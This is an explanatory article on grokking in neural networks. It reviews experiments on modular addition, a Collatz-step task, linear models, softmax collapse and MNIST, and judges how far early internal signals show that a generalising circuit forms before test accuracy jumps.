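Increasing the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.10, which is further evidence against the random search explanation. Across the noise and weight decay experiments, the delay ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, and most of this variation came from weight decay. When the embeddings were confined to the right subspace, the delay varied by only 130 steps across the same changes in noise and weight decay. This suggests that weight decay shortens the delay mainly by helping the embeddings reach the right subspace, although the networks with confined embeddings also had less memorisation for weight decay to remove.

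Whether a plateau appeared also depended on the training method. Training on small batches made the search for the right subspace about forty times faster, measured in epochs, and memorisation about three times slower, so the network memorised and generalised at almost the same time. Supplying the right subspace still made it generalise 74 times sooner, so the search took place even when there was no visible plateau.

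### Encouraging the right and the wrong structure

Howe trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, leaving the embeddings unconstrained but adding a loss term that pulls the representations of some inputs together and pushes the rest apart. By changing which inputs the term grouped together, he could encourage structure that matched the task or conflicted with it. The earlier comparison with copied weight norms came from this study.

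The groupings by sum, by difference and at random used the same form of loss and had the same distribution of group sizes. The difference a − b is the wrong answer to an addition problem, but a network can represent it with the same sines and cosines as the sum. A second paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), added two groupings. One put numbers into bands of ten, a regular structure that sines and cosines do not express well. The other paired only (a, b) with (b, a), which requires no knowledge of the answers.

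| What the extra loss grouped together | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 |
| Inputs with the same sum a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Inputs with the same difference a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Pairs in the same bands of ten | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| (a, b) and (b, a) | 15 of 15 |
| Nothing, with weight norms copied from the a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

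The network could generalise when its structure was built from suitable features, even if that structure was wrong for addition. Structure that required other features almost always kept the network from generalising in the available time. The copied norms show that weight size alone does not explain why the a + b runs succeeded.

These counts do not show that ordinary networks spend the plateau building the right structure. Constant pressure to form random groups might make a network fail because it conflicts with the circuit, whatever causes the delay in an ordinary run. When the extra loss encouraged the correct structure, 8 of the 30 runs failed to generalise in time, although all ten ordinary networks succeeded. At its strongest setting, this loss made the typical run only 1.25 times faster and the best run 2.75 times faster, and two of the ten runs did not generalise in time.

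Howe attributed the failures to the extra loss inflating the weights. He therefore kept the grouping by sum but held the weight norm at 45, close to its usual value after grokking. All ten networks then generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. His second paper showed that this speedup came from controlling the norm rather than from the added structure, because training without the extra loss was just as fast at the best norm.

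The extra loss made the networks less sensitive to the choice of norm. Each increase of 10 in the norm slowed generalisation by a factor of about 31 in ordinary training, but by only 1.22 with the grouping by sum. Howe used three seeds for each value.

Howe got clearer evidence about the plateau by applying the extra loss, the grouping by sum, for only part of training. When it was applied only during the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the ordinary speed. When it was applied only from epoch 2,000 to 4,000, all ten again generalised, at a median of 2.1 times the ordinary speed. Ordinary networks memorise within a few hundred epochs, so the later window came well into the plateau. A temporary push towards the right structure therefore made the jump in test accuracy happen earlier, even though the jump came thousands of epochs after the push ended.

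### A new decoder on a trained encoder

Another way to locate the delay is to keep one part of a trained network and retrain the other. Gomezjurado (2026) did this in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*. The network's encoder reads the digits of a number n, and its decoder has to write n/2 if n is even or 3n + 1 if n is odd. This is one step of the Collatz process, a well-known puzzle in number theory. The encoder and decoder have six layers each, so the decoder does much more than the single-layer readouts in the previous experiments.

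Gomezjurado froze an encoder from a fully trained network and trained a new decoder on top of it, using 1,000 integers. For comparison, she trained another new decoder on top of a frozen random encoder, and she trained a whole network from scratch. The accuracies are averages over three seeds.

| Network | Accuracy at step 2,000 | Accuracy at step 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New decoder, trained encoder | 95% | 96% |
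| New decoder, random encoder | 22% | 27% |
| Whole network from scratch | 31% | 37% |

With a good encoder, the decoder learned the task almost immediately. Ordinary training was therefore slow because a good encoder took a long time to learn, at least with only 1,000 examples and the one learning rate tested.

But the encoder had trained for 500,000 steps, more than ten times the roughly 44,000 the original network took to generalise, so the experiment does not show that the encoder was already good during the plateau. To find out when the encoder became useful, Gomezjurado froze earlier versions of it and trained a new decoder on each for 1,000 steps.

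| Encoder taken from step | Accuracy with a new decoder |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 200,000 | 93% |
| 500,000 | 94% |

The encoder was hardly more useful at step 10,000 than at step 2,000. It had improved considerably by step 50,000, but the network had generalised by then, and there is no measurement in between because Gomezjurado left out step 20,000 after a loss spike. Much of the improvement came after generalisation. These figures come from one seed, and a decoder trained for more than 1,000 steps might have made better use of the early encoders. Even so, they give little support to the idea that the encoder was nearly finished during the plateau and only the decoder was missing. An earlier version of the paper concluded this, partly because simple classifiers could read properties such as parity from the encoder by step 2,000. The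 same properties can also be read from a random encoder.

With 50,000 training integers, the trained encoder no longer helped. Whole networks trained from scratch reached 99% accuracy in 1,500 steps. New decoders needed 2,750 steps on the random encoder and 5,000 to 6,000 on the trained one, whose training data had contained only smaller numbers.

### Construction, removal or both?

Rotating the embeddings at step 5,000 and encouraging the right groups from epoch 2,000, both after memorisation, each made the network generalise about twice as fast. These better features would probably have made little difference if the generalising circuit had been complete early in the plateau and the network only had to remove its memorised answers. The two interventions are better evidence that the circuit is built slowly than the experiments that supplied the right features from the start, because those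 experiments largely prevented memorisation.

Removing the memorised solution still matters, because the jump in test accuracy doesn't depend only on how far the circuit has developed. In the ordinary runs by Jeong and colleagues, the memorised part of the output disappeared only as test accuracy rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies made their network more accurate during training, so activity outside those frequencies was hiding some of what the circuit could do. When Varma and colleagues took networks with a complete circuit and continued training them on too little data, memorised answers took over again.

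For S5 and modular addition, the evidence therefore suggests that building the generalising circuit takes up most of the delay, while removing the memorised answers affects when test accuracy rises. The two processes also overlap, since on S5 the decisive patterns overtook the sign during the same final stretch of the plateau in which the memorised answers disappeared. No experiment has yet removed only the memorised answers at successive points in the plateau and measured how much of the delay remained.

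The network starts building the generalising circuit earlier on some tasks than on others. For modular addition, excluded loss rose through almost the whole plateau. For S5, the embeddings moved towards the right subspace throughout the plateau, but the patterns that solve the task started to grow only midway through it. On the Collatz task, the encoder had barely become more useful by step 10,000, nearly a quarter of the way to generalising.

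### Do the results transfer beyond algebraic tasks?

The most direct experiments depend on knowing the solution in advance. Jeong and colleagues can calculate the right subspace only when the network receives the elements of a group as separate symbols. If an ordinary encoder processes the inputs first, their method does no better than a random subspace, and on tasks without algebraic structure the right subspace is undefined. Howe's groupings also relied on knowing which features the finished circuit would use. Pairing (a, b) with (b, a) comes closest to a method researchers could use without that knowledge, because many kinds of data have known symmetries. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Howe did not test whether such approximate symmetries would help.

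He tried two artificial grammars in which the network had to match verbs to their subjects. The network generalised at once, without a plateau, reaching a median accuracy of 90% by epoch 500, but then got worse, ending at 73%. Encouraging the right groups raised accuracy somewhat but did not stop the decline.

Researchers need only the correct answers to calculate critical dimension, so they can use it for almost any classification task. Chou and colleagues found gradual improvement on sparse parity, which has no group of elements for the network to learn but is still an artificial task with a short exact rule. Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by changing α in networks that classify handwritten digits, a task further from algebra. But when Chou and colleagues examined grokking on the same kind of images, they found that the encoder got worse during the plateau.

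## Delayed generalisation with no hidden circuit behind it

In several experiments, including the digit experiment, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy although no circuit is forming in between. The clearest examples are linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A linear model has no layers in which a circuit could form, and its training is simple enough to solve exactly.

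### The same curves from a linear model

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear "student" to imitate a linear "teacher" with fixed random weights. The inputs were lists of random numbers. Training reduced the student's squared error, and an answer counted as correct if its squared error was below a tolerance ε.

Let D be the student's weights minus the teacher's. D can be split into perpendicular components d₁, d₂ and so on, along directions in which the training inputs are uncorrelated. Let νᵢ be the average squared size of the training inputs along direction i. For new inputs, this average is 1 in every direction. The average errors are then

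training error = Σ νᵢdᵢ²

test error = Σ dᵢ²

and gradient descent with a small learning rate η shrinks each component exponentially:

dᵢ(t) = dᵢ(0) e^(−2ηνᵢt)

If the training inputs happen to vary little along some direction, νᵢ is small. A mistake in that direction hardly affects the training error, so training corrects it slowly. The same mistake contributes fully to the error on new inputs. Both errors fall from the first step, but the test error falls more slowly.

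In this model, accuracy depends only on the error and reaches 95% when the error is a quarter of ε. The table uses the formulas that Levi and colleagues derived for late training, applied to one of their set-ups, which has 1,000 weights, about 1,110 training examples, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001. The training and test errors both start at about 1.

| Step | Training error | Test error | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
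|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0032 | 0.088 | 42% | 8% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

Test accuracy reaches 95% about 20,500 steps after training accuracy does, but nothing changes in the model at that point. With a tolerance 100 times looser, the delay in the same run would be only about 2,000 steps. Levi and colleagues concluded that grokking in this model is an artefact of how accuracy is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same objection about emergent abilities.

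The delay also depends on the ratio of weights to training examples. It disappears when there are many examples per weight and grows without limit as the ratio approaches 1. When the ratio is above 1, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, and without weight decay the student never learns the teacher's weights.

The student's weights approach the teacher's from the start. The squared distance between them is the test error, so a plot of test loss would show this progress without any measurement of the student's internals. The example shows that a late rise in test accuracy doesn't by itself establish a switch from memorising to understanding, but it doesn't explain the main run by Nanda and colleagues, where test loss stayed flat for most of the plateau.

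### Waiting for weight decay

Test loss can lag in a linear model too. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) studied linear models with more weights than training examples. The training examples constrain the weights of such a model in only some directions. In the other directions, as in Kim's linear models, only weight decay removes the random starting weights, which cause errors on new inputs. Weight decay multiplies these weights by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, so halving λ roughly doubles the time until the model generalises. Xu and colleagues proved that these models can fit the training data early, generalise poorly for a long time and eventually generalise well.

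In the default experiment, with 1,000 weights, 100 examples, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 by about step 1,500, while the test error stays above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. A model with all its weights at zero would have a test error of 0.001, so the trained model only has to lose its random starting weights to get below 0.01.

Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a two-layer neural network on a task whose correct answer is always zero. This network too fitted its training data long before its test error fell, although the task requires no computation.

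These curves get their shape partly from the logarithmic time axis that researchers in this field often use, which makes a steady decay look like a plateau followed by a sudden drop. With ηλ = 0.0001, for example, the error from the leftover weights falls by 2% in the first 100 steps, 18% in the first 1,000 and 86% in the first 10,000.

The leftover weights in such a model shrink at a constant rate from the first step. This shrinkage is an early signal of generalisation, but it reflects only the removal of those weights. A delay inversely proportional to weight decay is therefore poor evidence that a network is building a circuit.

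### A delay that depends on the test set

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay whose presence depends on the choice of test examples. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of points with a straight line. The correct line passes through the origin, but the classifier also learns an offset b that can move its line away from the origin.

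Once the classifier fits its training data, the training points closest to the line, called support vectors, have most of the influence on further updates. If one group has more support vectors than the other, the imbalance pushes the offset b away from zero. The line's distance from the origin is |b| divided by the size of the weights. The offset settles at a fixed value while the weights grow only logarithmically, so the line moves back towards the origin extremely slowly.

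Few ordinary test points lie in the thin strip between the learned line and the correct one. In one experiment, accuracy on ordinary test points was close to 100% after about 100 epochs. The researchers then tested the classifier on points within 0.01 of the correct line, in a square ten units wide. Accuracy on these points rose, dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. For most of that time, the same weights would have counted as generalising on the ordinary test set but failing on the other.

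Vedantam and colleagues acknowledged that this is not the usual form of grokking. Internal measurements would show the offset getting worse before the line slowly improved. The result limits any claim about when a model "acquired" an ability, because the apparent time can depend on how hard the test is.

Other papers report delayed generalisation in more kinds of model. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) obtains the delay without slingshots, regularisation or rounding errors. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports it in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons, and shows that adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs can lengthen the delay.

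### Fitting, learning and generalising as separate events

The model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* comes closer to the circuit account because it has one useful feature to learn. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, so it always gives the label away, but its signal strength ε is small. The other d inputs, the nuisance features, are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model's output is

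f = uv × (core feature) + w · (nuisance features)

where u and v are single weights and w is a list of d weights. The core feature contributes θ = εuv in the direction of the right label, and ideally θ is 1. Test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is the size of the nuisance weights.

With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, the model can exploit chance correlations to get about 99.9% of its training answers right almost immediately. The core contribution grows much more slowly because, like the lookup tables in the simulation by Varma and colleagues, it depends on the product of two small weights. Without weight decay, θ follows an S-shaped curve on a timescale of

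1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

where n is the number of examples. For ε = 0.01, this timescale is 500. If θ starts at 0.001, the formulas give the following values, with time measured as learning rate times steps.

| Time | Core contribution θ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 3,000 | 0.29 | 55% |
| 3,500 | 0.52 | 64% |
| 4,000 | 0.75 | 84% |
| 4,500 | 0.89 | 99.7% |

When the core feature has reached half its final strength, test accuracy is still below 65% because the nuisance weights interfere with it. A core contribution of 0.83 is enough for 95% accuracy with 360 nuisance features, but with 395 the interference is worse and the same contribution gives only about 71%. So as the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples, the model can learn the useful feature and still take a long time to generalise.

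Weight decay can also prevent the model from ever generalising here. With 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 does this by shrinking the core contribution towards zero.

Tracking θ would show the same pattern that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition, with the useful part growing smoothly while test accuracy stays near chance. But here the useful part is a product of two weights acting on a feature that was in the input from the beginning, so internal growth before test accuracy jumps doesn't by itself show that a network is assembling an algorithm. For modular addition, we can draw that conclusion because there is evidence that the finished network calculates with sines and cosines.

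### When rounding stops learning

A plateau can also mean that learning has stopped. The rounding error that causes the slingshot spikes arises in the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. When the correct answer's score is far enough above the others, the other terms are too small to change the total, so the computer records a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of 0. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues called this softmax collapse and showed that it can stop learning, because the correct answer's score then receives no gradient.

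Scores become this large because a network that already fits its training data can keep reducing the loss by scaling them up, without changing any of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that updates after memorisation pointed largely in the direction that rescales the existing weights, especially in the output layer.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs used for training, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, it began to rise but stopped when collapse set in, which happened later with the softmax calculated in 64-bit arithmetic. To test this directly, they artificially cut off learning from the correct answers' scores at epoch 6,000 in a network that was generalising, and it stopped improving.

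Two changes to training had different effects:

- **Preventing collapse.** The researchers replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. The network trained on 40% of the pairs then grokked without weight decay, even though its weights grew substantially.
- **Preventing rescaling.** They removed from each update the part that points along the current weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

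Collapse can explain why some networks never generalise, but Prieto and colleagues attributed the delay in networks that do generalise to rescaling. Barron and colleagues' results support this distinction. When they corrected the loss function to remove the rounding error, networks grokked faster but still with some delay. On four modular arithmetic tasks, the corrected loss in 32-bit arithmetic matched the standard loss in 64-bit arithmetic, and both reached 100% test accuracy.

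During a complete collapse, a measure such as restricted loss would not steadily improve, and training for longer would not help. The training and test accuracy curves could look the same as those of a network in which a circuit is slowly forming. Counting the training examples whose loss is exactly zero would distinguish the two cases.

Collapse also weakens the case that circuits need weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no sign of the circuit in their run without weight decay. They computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, which only delays collapse until the correct answer's logit leads by about 37, so rounding may have stopped learning in that run. When Prieto and colleagues prevented collapse, the output weights of a network trained without weight decay concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the 2023 circuit. They called this evidence superficial because they did not analyse the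 rest of the network.

These problems arise mainly when training continues long after a network has fitted its data. Barron and colleagues noted that such extreme leads are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The replacement softmax lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%.

### Grokking on handwritten digits

Grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, had seemed to show that the phenomenon extends beyond artificial tasks. Chou and colleagues re-examined an example that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark published in 2022. The original experiment produced the delay in generalisation by multiplying the starting weights by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images.

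The network's test accuracy eventually rose to only about 80%. Chou and colleagues pointed out that a support vector machine, an older method that separates classes by the widest possible gap, easily reaches about 98% on MNIST. Support vector machines typically reach that accuracy when trained on all 60,000 images, so the network's small training set probably accounts for part of the difference.

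Analysing the encoder and readout separately gave stronger evidence. Before the jump, a newly fitted readout became less accurate and the critical dimension rose, so the encoder's representation was getting worse. The network's own readout also had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the refitted one. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and these signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues concluded that the late improvement came from a poorly adjusted readout on top of a deteriorating representation.

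Rounding errors may contribute to the delay in similar set-ups. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 200 MNIST images, starting from weights 100 times their usual size. Softmax collapse, a rounding error in the softmax, affected almost every example from early in training, and test accuracy jumped only after weight decay had shrunk the weights enough to reduce it.

In the network that Chou and colleagues examined, a researcher who forecast generalisation from representation quality would have predicted the opposite of what happened. The case therefore counts against a general rule that representations improve before test accuracy does. It also removes one of the main examples used to argue that we can learn about ordinary image recognition from grokking on algebraic tasks.

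### Are these the same phenomenon?

Someone who accepts the circuit account can reply that these cases, though also called grokking, are a different phenomenon from grokking on modular addition. Chou and colleagues drew a similar distinction between "genuine" and "spurious" grokking. There are good grounds for it, since test loss falls throughout in Levi and colleagues' model, and the MNIST network never became very accurate. Networks that grok modular addition can reach near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, and researchers have found the mechanism responsible and disabled it.

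One proposed test, whether the delay disappears under ordinary training, does not separate the cases well. The delay did disappear on MNIST, but it also disappears on modular addition with enough training data. If grokking were spurious whenever it needed an unusual training setup, much of the algebraic evidence would be spurious too. The better test is whether the network's internal representation improves during the plateau. It improved on modular addition and deteriorated on MNIST.

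Most studies define grokking by its training and test curves. Under that definition, it has several causes, and only some involve a growing circuit. If the word instead covers only cases in which a generalising circuit develops during the plateau, the finding that the circuit starts to form before test accuracy jumps becomes partly true by definition. Applying that finding to a new task would then require evidence of such a circuit on that task, which accuracy curves cannot provide.

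## What an early internal signal does and does not prove

Evidence of a growing circuit has to come from inside the network, but many internal quantities change early in training, and an early change may have nothing to do with the circuit. Sivasankar (2026) overlooked this in the first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, from June, which called an internal signal a causal precursor of grokking. The October version withdraws that claim and lists the earlier mistakes.

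### What the signal counts

The signal measures whether the units in one layer of a two-block transformer agree on a frequency. In the October version, Sivasankar calculates it in three steps:

1. Average each unit's activation over all inputs that have the same answer, which gives one number per answer.
2. Use a Fourier transform to find the strongest frequency in that list of numbers.
3. Count how many units share the most common strongest frequency, and adjust the count for the agreement expected by chance.

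The score is 1 if all the units share a frequency, and the units count as synchronised at 0.50 or above. A good circuit can still score low. For example, the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' main network were split among five frequencies, so it might never have counted as synchronised.

### An intervention on the wrong variable

In the first version's main run, a network learned addition modulo 97. An earlier form of the score reached 0.84 by step 1,000, but test accuracy didn't jump until about step 4,000. Sivasankar concluded that the circuit was already complete at step 1,000, and that weight decay removed memorised answers during the rest of the plateau.

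To test this, Sivasankar continued training from step 1,000 with different strengths of weight decay. The jump came after another 3,000 steps with a weight decay of 1, after 1,500 with 2, and after 1,000 with 3. The first version of the paper presented this as causal evidence.

But every run started from the same network, with the same synchronisation, so the experiment could show only that weight decay affects the delay. Kim's linear models produce the same inverse relationship without any circuit, and stronger weight decay might also have helped to complete an unfinished circuit. Testing whether synchronisation matters would require varying it while holding weight decay fixed.

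Another result in the first version was already evidence against a complete circuit. Removing the layer in which Sivasankar measured synchronisation lowered the finished network's accuracy only from 99.8% to 88.0%, whereas removing any of the other three main components lowered it to 12% or less. Synchronisation in that layer was therefore weak evidence that the rest of the computation was ready. The first version also put synchronisation in the main run at step 1,000 in one place and step 2,500 in another. After a reader pointed out such inconsistencies, Sivasankar stopped relying on the addition experiments.

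The significance test was also faulty. It compared the real score with scores from repeatedly shuffled labels, which works only if shuffling changes the score. Here the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, so the test could not show how high the score might be by chance.

In the October version, Sivasankar compared the scores with those of 200 untrained networks per task. For multiplication modulo 97, 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.24. When random noise replaced a network's activations, 5% of scores were above 0.02, so noise would have been far too lenient a baseline. On tasks based on other groups, 3 of 1,200 untrained networks scored above 0.50.

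### Why an early lead is weak evidence

An early lead is not enough to show that a circuit has formed. In all 179 runs that grokked in the October version, memorisation came before the jump in test accuracy, and its average lead was longer than that of any synchronisation signal. Judged by lead alone, training accuracy would be better evidence of a circuit than synchronisation, but it cannot distinguish memorised answers from calculated ones. Grokking starts with memorisation by definition, so anything that changes while a network is fitting its training data will have a long lead over the jump.

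A signal closely tied to the circuit's progress should also appear earlier in networks that generalise earlier. Across all the runs, however, the rank correlation between synchronisation time and jump time was only 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Synchronisation time therefore accounts for about 3% (0.18 squared) of the variation in the order in which the networks grokked, so on its own it is a poor guide to when the jump will come. Synchronisation may still be part of building the circuit, because networks could start building it at similar times and finish at very different ones.

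The signal also did not always appear during the plateau. Sivasankar applied a stricter rule that required the score to stay above the threshold for 500 steps. For multiplication modulo 59 and 97, 35 of 39 such signals began during the plateau, but modulo 113 only 12 of 20 did. On one of the other groups, half of the signals came before the network had memorised its training data.

### The same activations in a different order

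The first version reported that in multiplication, synchronisation came 10,000 steps after the jump, and concluded that the early signal was specific to addition. But it had averaged the activations over inputs with the same sum, while the answer to a multiplication problem depends on the product. Correcting this raised the question of what order to list the answers in before the Fourier transform.

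Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the natural order for multiplication is by the exponent, called the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The table lists the average activations of two imaginary neurons in that order.

| Answer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
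| Neuron B | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

Both neurons go through one wave, with B a quarter of a wave behind A, so they share a frequency. When the answers are listed from 1 to 6, A's values become 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, with a strongest frequency of three waves. B's become 0, 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87, 0, with a strongest frequency of one wave. The measure would now count the neurons as having different frequencies, even though the neurons have not changed.

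Sivasankar compared these orders and random ones in 60 networks that learned multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. The score for the discrete-logarithm order was the first to reach the 0.50 threshold in all 60 networks, and in 59 when the score had to stay there for 500 steps.

That comparison favours the discrete-logarithm order. Untrained networks already score higher in it, and a layer that has settled on a single frequency scores only about 0.35 to 0.40 in the other orders, so it may never reach 0.50 in them. Sivasankar therefore also required every reading to rise by the same amount above its untrained level. The discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime, even when the required rise was only 0.10. This is better evidence that the order affects when structure becomes visible.

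Sivasankar tested six other groups, using each group's basic patterns instead of frequencies, and the results were less consistent. With the fixed threshold, these patterns revealed structure earlier than random orders did on all six groups. With equal rises, they did so in all ten comparisons on four groups, in seven of ten on a fifth, and in none on the sixth, a group of rotations and reflections. About half of the structure in that sixth group lay in patterns that the measure leaves out.

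Putting the numbers in a poor order can also hide differences between circuits. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026) compares two artificial multiplication circuits that use different frequencies. Their similarity was 0.9998 (where 1 means identical) with the numbers in their usual order, but 0.0000 in discrete-logarithm order. The usual order spreads each circuit's strength almost evenly over all frequencies, so different circuits look alike.

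A flat signal in the wrong basis is therefore poor evidence that a network is making no progress. But choosing the right basis requires some knowledge of how the network will solve the task.

### What a random encoder already contains

Researchers who don't know the circuit often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's internal representations. A probe's success doesn't prove that the network has learned to compute that property, as Gomezjurado showed with a random encoder on the Collatz task.

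Probes for remainders, such as whether the input number was even, did equally well on the trained encoder, the random encoder and the raw digits. These remainders often depend on a single digit. In base 8, for example, the last digit determines the remainder after division by 2, 4 or 8. A random encoder still gives different digits different representations, so the probe itself can learn which ones correspond to even numbers.

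The trained encoder did better only on properties that combine several digits, which a linear probe cannot easily compute from the digits alone. A probe that succeeds early in the plateau is therefore informative only if it does better than it would on an untrained network.

### Measures that assume the destination

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely in grokking. But even there, looking back from the finished circuit can suggest steady progress where there was none.

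Suppose a network's weights took T random steps of equal size, with no tendency in any direction. The correlation between how far the weights had moved after t steps and how far they had moved by the end would be

√(t/T)

which is 0.5 a quarter of the way through, 0.71 halfway and 0.87 three quarters of the way. A measure of resemblance to the finished network would rise smoothly throughout, although the network was heading nowhere in particular.

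Restricted loss is harder to lower by accident, because the finished circuit's frequencies have to produce correct answers. But choosing those frequencies after training still makes the circuit's formation look more direct than it was, because the measure leaves out other frequencies that may have been just as strong early on.

The result also depends on when a network counts as finished. Truong tracked the frequencies in 32 networks per task and found that they kept changing after test accuracy jumped. The median network took about 350 steps to complete half of this later change and 1,250 to 1,850 steps, depending on the task, to complete 90% of it. A researcher who stopped training soon after the jump would be comparing earlier checkpoints with a circuit that was still changing. Nanda and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training until long after the jump.

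Researchers need to study networks that never generalise to find out whether the signal also appears without a later jump in test accuracy. This is difficult because the measure is defined using the finished circuit, which these networks lack.

### Frequencies in networks that did not generalise

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) examined networks of this kind in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. Their theory compares two regions of weight space, one where training loss is low and one where test loss is low. A network groks if it enters the training region early and reaches the overlap with the test region much later. The delay can be longer when the regions differ more.

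This comes close to describing grokking rather than explaining it, since a network that has memorised without generalising must lie in one region and outside the other. It is also compatible with the circuit account, because a growing circuit could bring the network into the overlap. But the theory led Tian and colleagues to a useful experiment, based on their prediction that a network would not grok the usual modular addition task if the training data contained less information about the test data, even with the same number of examples.

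Tian and colleagues trained transformers on half of the pairs modulo 97, as in their ordinary runs, but always kept (a, b) and (b, a) together in either the training or the test data. Test accuracy stayed low for 150,000 epochs in all ten runs. In the weights that connect the neurons to the scores, some frequencies were still stronger than others, though much less clearly than in a network that had grokked. They concluded that using these frequencies as a progress measure was misleading here, because they suggested slight progress when test accuracy showed none.

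Uneven frequencies are not enough to show that a network will generalise, but this is weaker evidence against the 2023 measures. Tian and colleagues compared plots of the weights, and even random weights would be somewhat uneven. A threshold set with untrained networks might have separated the two cases. Restricted and excluded loss also test whether the frequencies affect the answers, which such a plot does not.

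The faint frequencies could also have belonged to a circuit that was forming very slowly. If (a, b) and (b, a) count as one sum, a random half of the pairs covers about 75% of all sums, while the special split covers only 50%. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the pairs, which covered about 51% of the sums, and their networks did grok. But they used weight decay and Tian and colleagues did not, so Tian and colleagues' networks may have needed more time.

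### Five checks

These cases suggest five checks for anyone who wants to argue from an early signal to an early circuit:

1. Measure the signal in untrained networks, since their scores can be well above those of random noise.
2. Give every signal under comparison the same threshold, or require the same rise above its own baseline.
3. Include runs that never generalise, to see whether the signal appears in them too.
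4. Remove the supposed circuit at checkpoints during the plateau, and see whether the answers depend on it.
5. Change the signal directly, with a control that disturbs the network equally in some other way.

The second check can reverse a conclusion. In an unpublished draft, Sivasankar required a score of 0.80 from a comparison measure but only 0.50 from the main one. On one group, the comparison measure with random orders reached its threshold before the jump in 1 of 20 runs, which seemed to show that random orders destroyed the signal. With a threshold of 0.50 for both measures, it did so in 19 of 20.

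### How the 2023 finding fares

The 2023 finding is strongest on ablation, the fourth check. Nanda and colleagues removed or isolated the key frequencies throughout training and found that the network's answers came to depend on them before test accuracy jumped. This supports the claim that a partly working circuit was already in use during the plateau, because a pattern that was merely present in the weights would not have had this effect.

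Their evidence on untrained networks is less formal but fairly convincing. They followed each run from the start, when restricted loss was high, though unlike Sivasankar they did not measure a large sample of untrained networks. An untrained network is very unlikely to get a low restricted loss by chance, because the key frequencies would have to give the right answer to thousands of sums. An untrained baseline matters more for their Gini coefficient, which is above zero even for random weights.

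They did not apply a common threshold to restricted loss and test loss, although the two are in the same units. This barely weakens the claim that the circuit started to form early. It matters more for the claim that the circuit had "formed" before the jump in test accuracy, because that claim depends on how low restricted loss must be for the circuit to count as formed.

The evidence from runs that never generalised is thin because it comes from a single network, trained without weight decay. If rounding stopped that network from learning, almost any signal would have stayed flat. A better control would be a network that keeps changing but doesn't generalise. Nanda and colleagues trained possible candidates, such as networks given only 20% of the pairs, but did not report the two measures for them.

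Nanda and colleagues also did not intervene on the circuit during training. They varied weight decay and the amount of data, but these also affect memorisation. Later experiments partly fill this gap. Jeong and colleagues, and also Howe, encouraged useful features during the plateau, and the jump in test accuracy came sooner. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes a similar approach for a signal based on the shape of the loss surface, in which runs start from the same weights and either strengthen or suppress the signal.

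Truong's experiment has the clearest control for the effect of disturbing the weights. It used pairs of networks that had not yet grokked, and treated each network's weights as a vector with a length and a direction. When one network was given the other's direction but kept its own length, it developed the other's eventual frequencies in all 20 pairs. When only its length was changed, it still developed its own eventual frequencies in all 20. Rotating the weights by the same angle in a random direction favoured neither network's frequencies, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the result.

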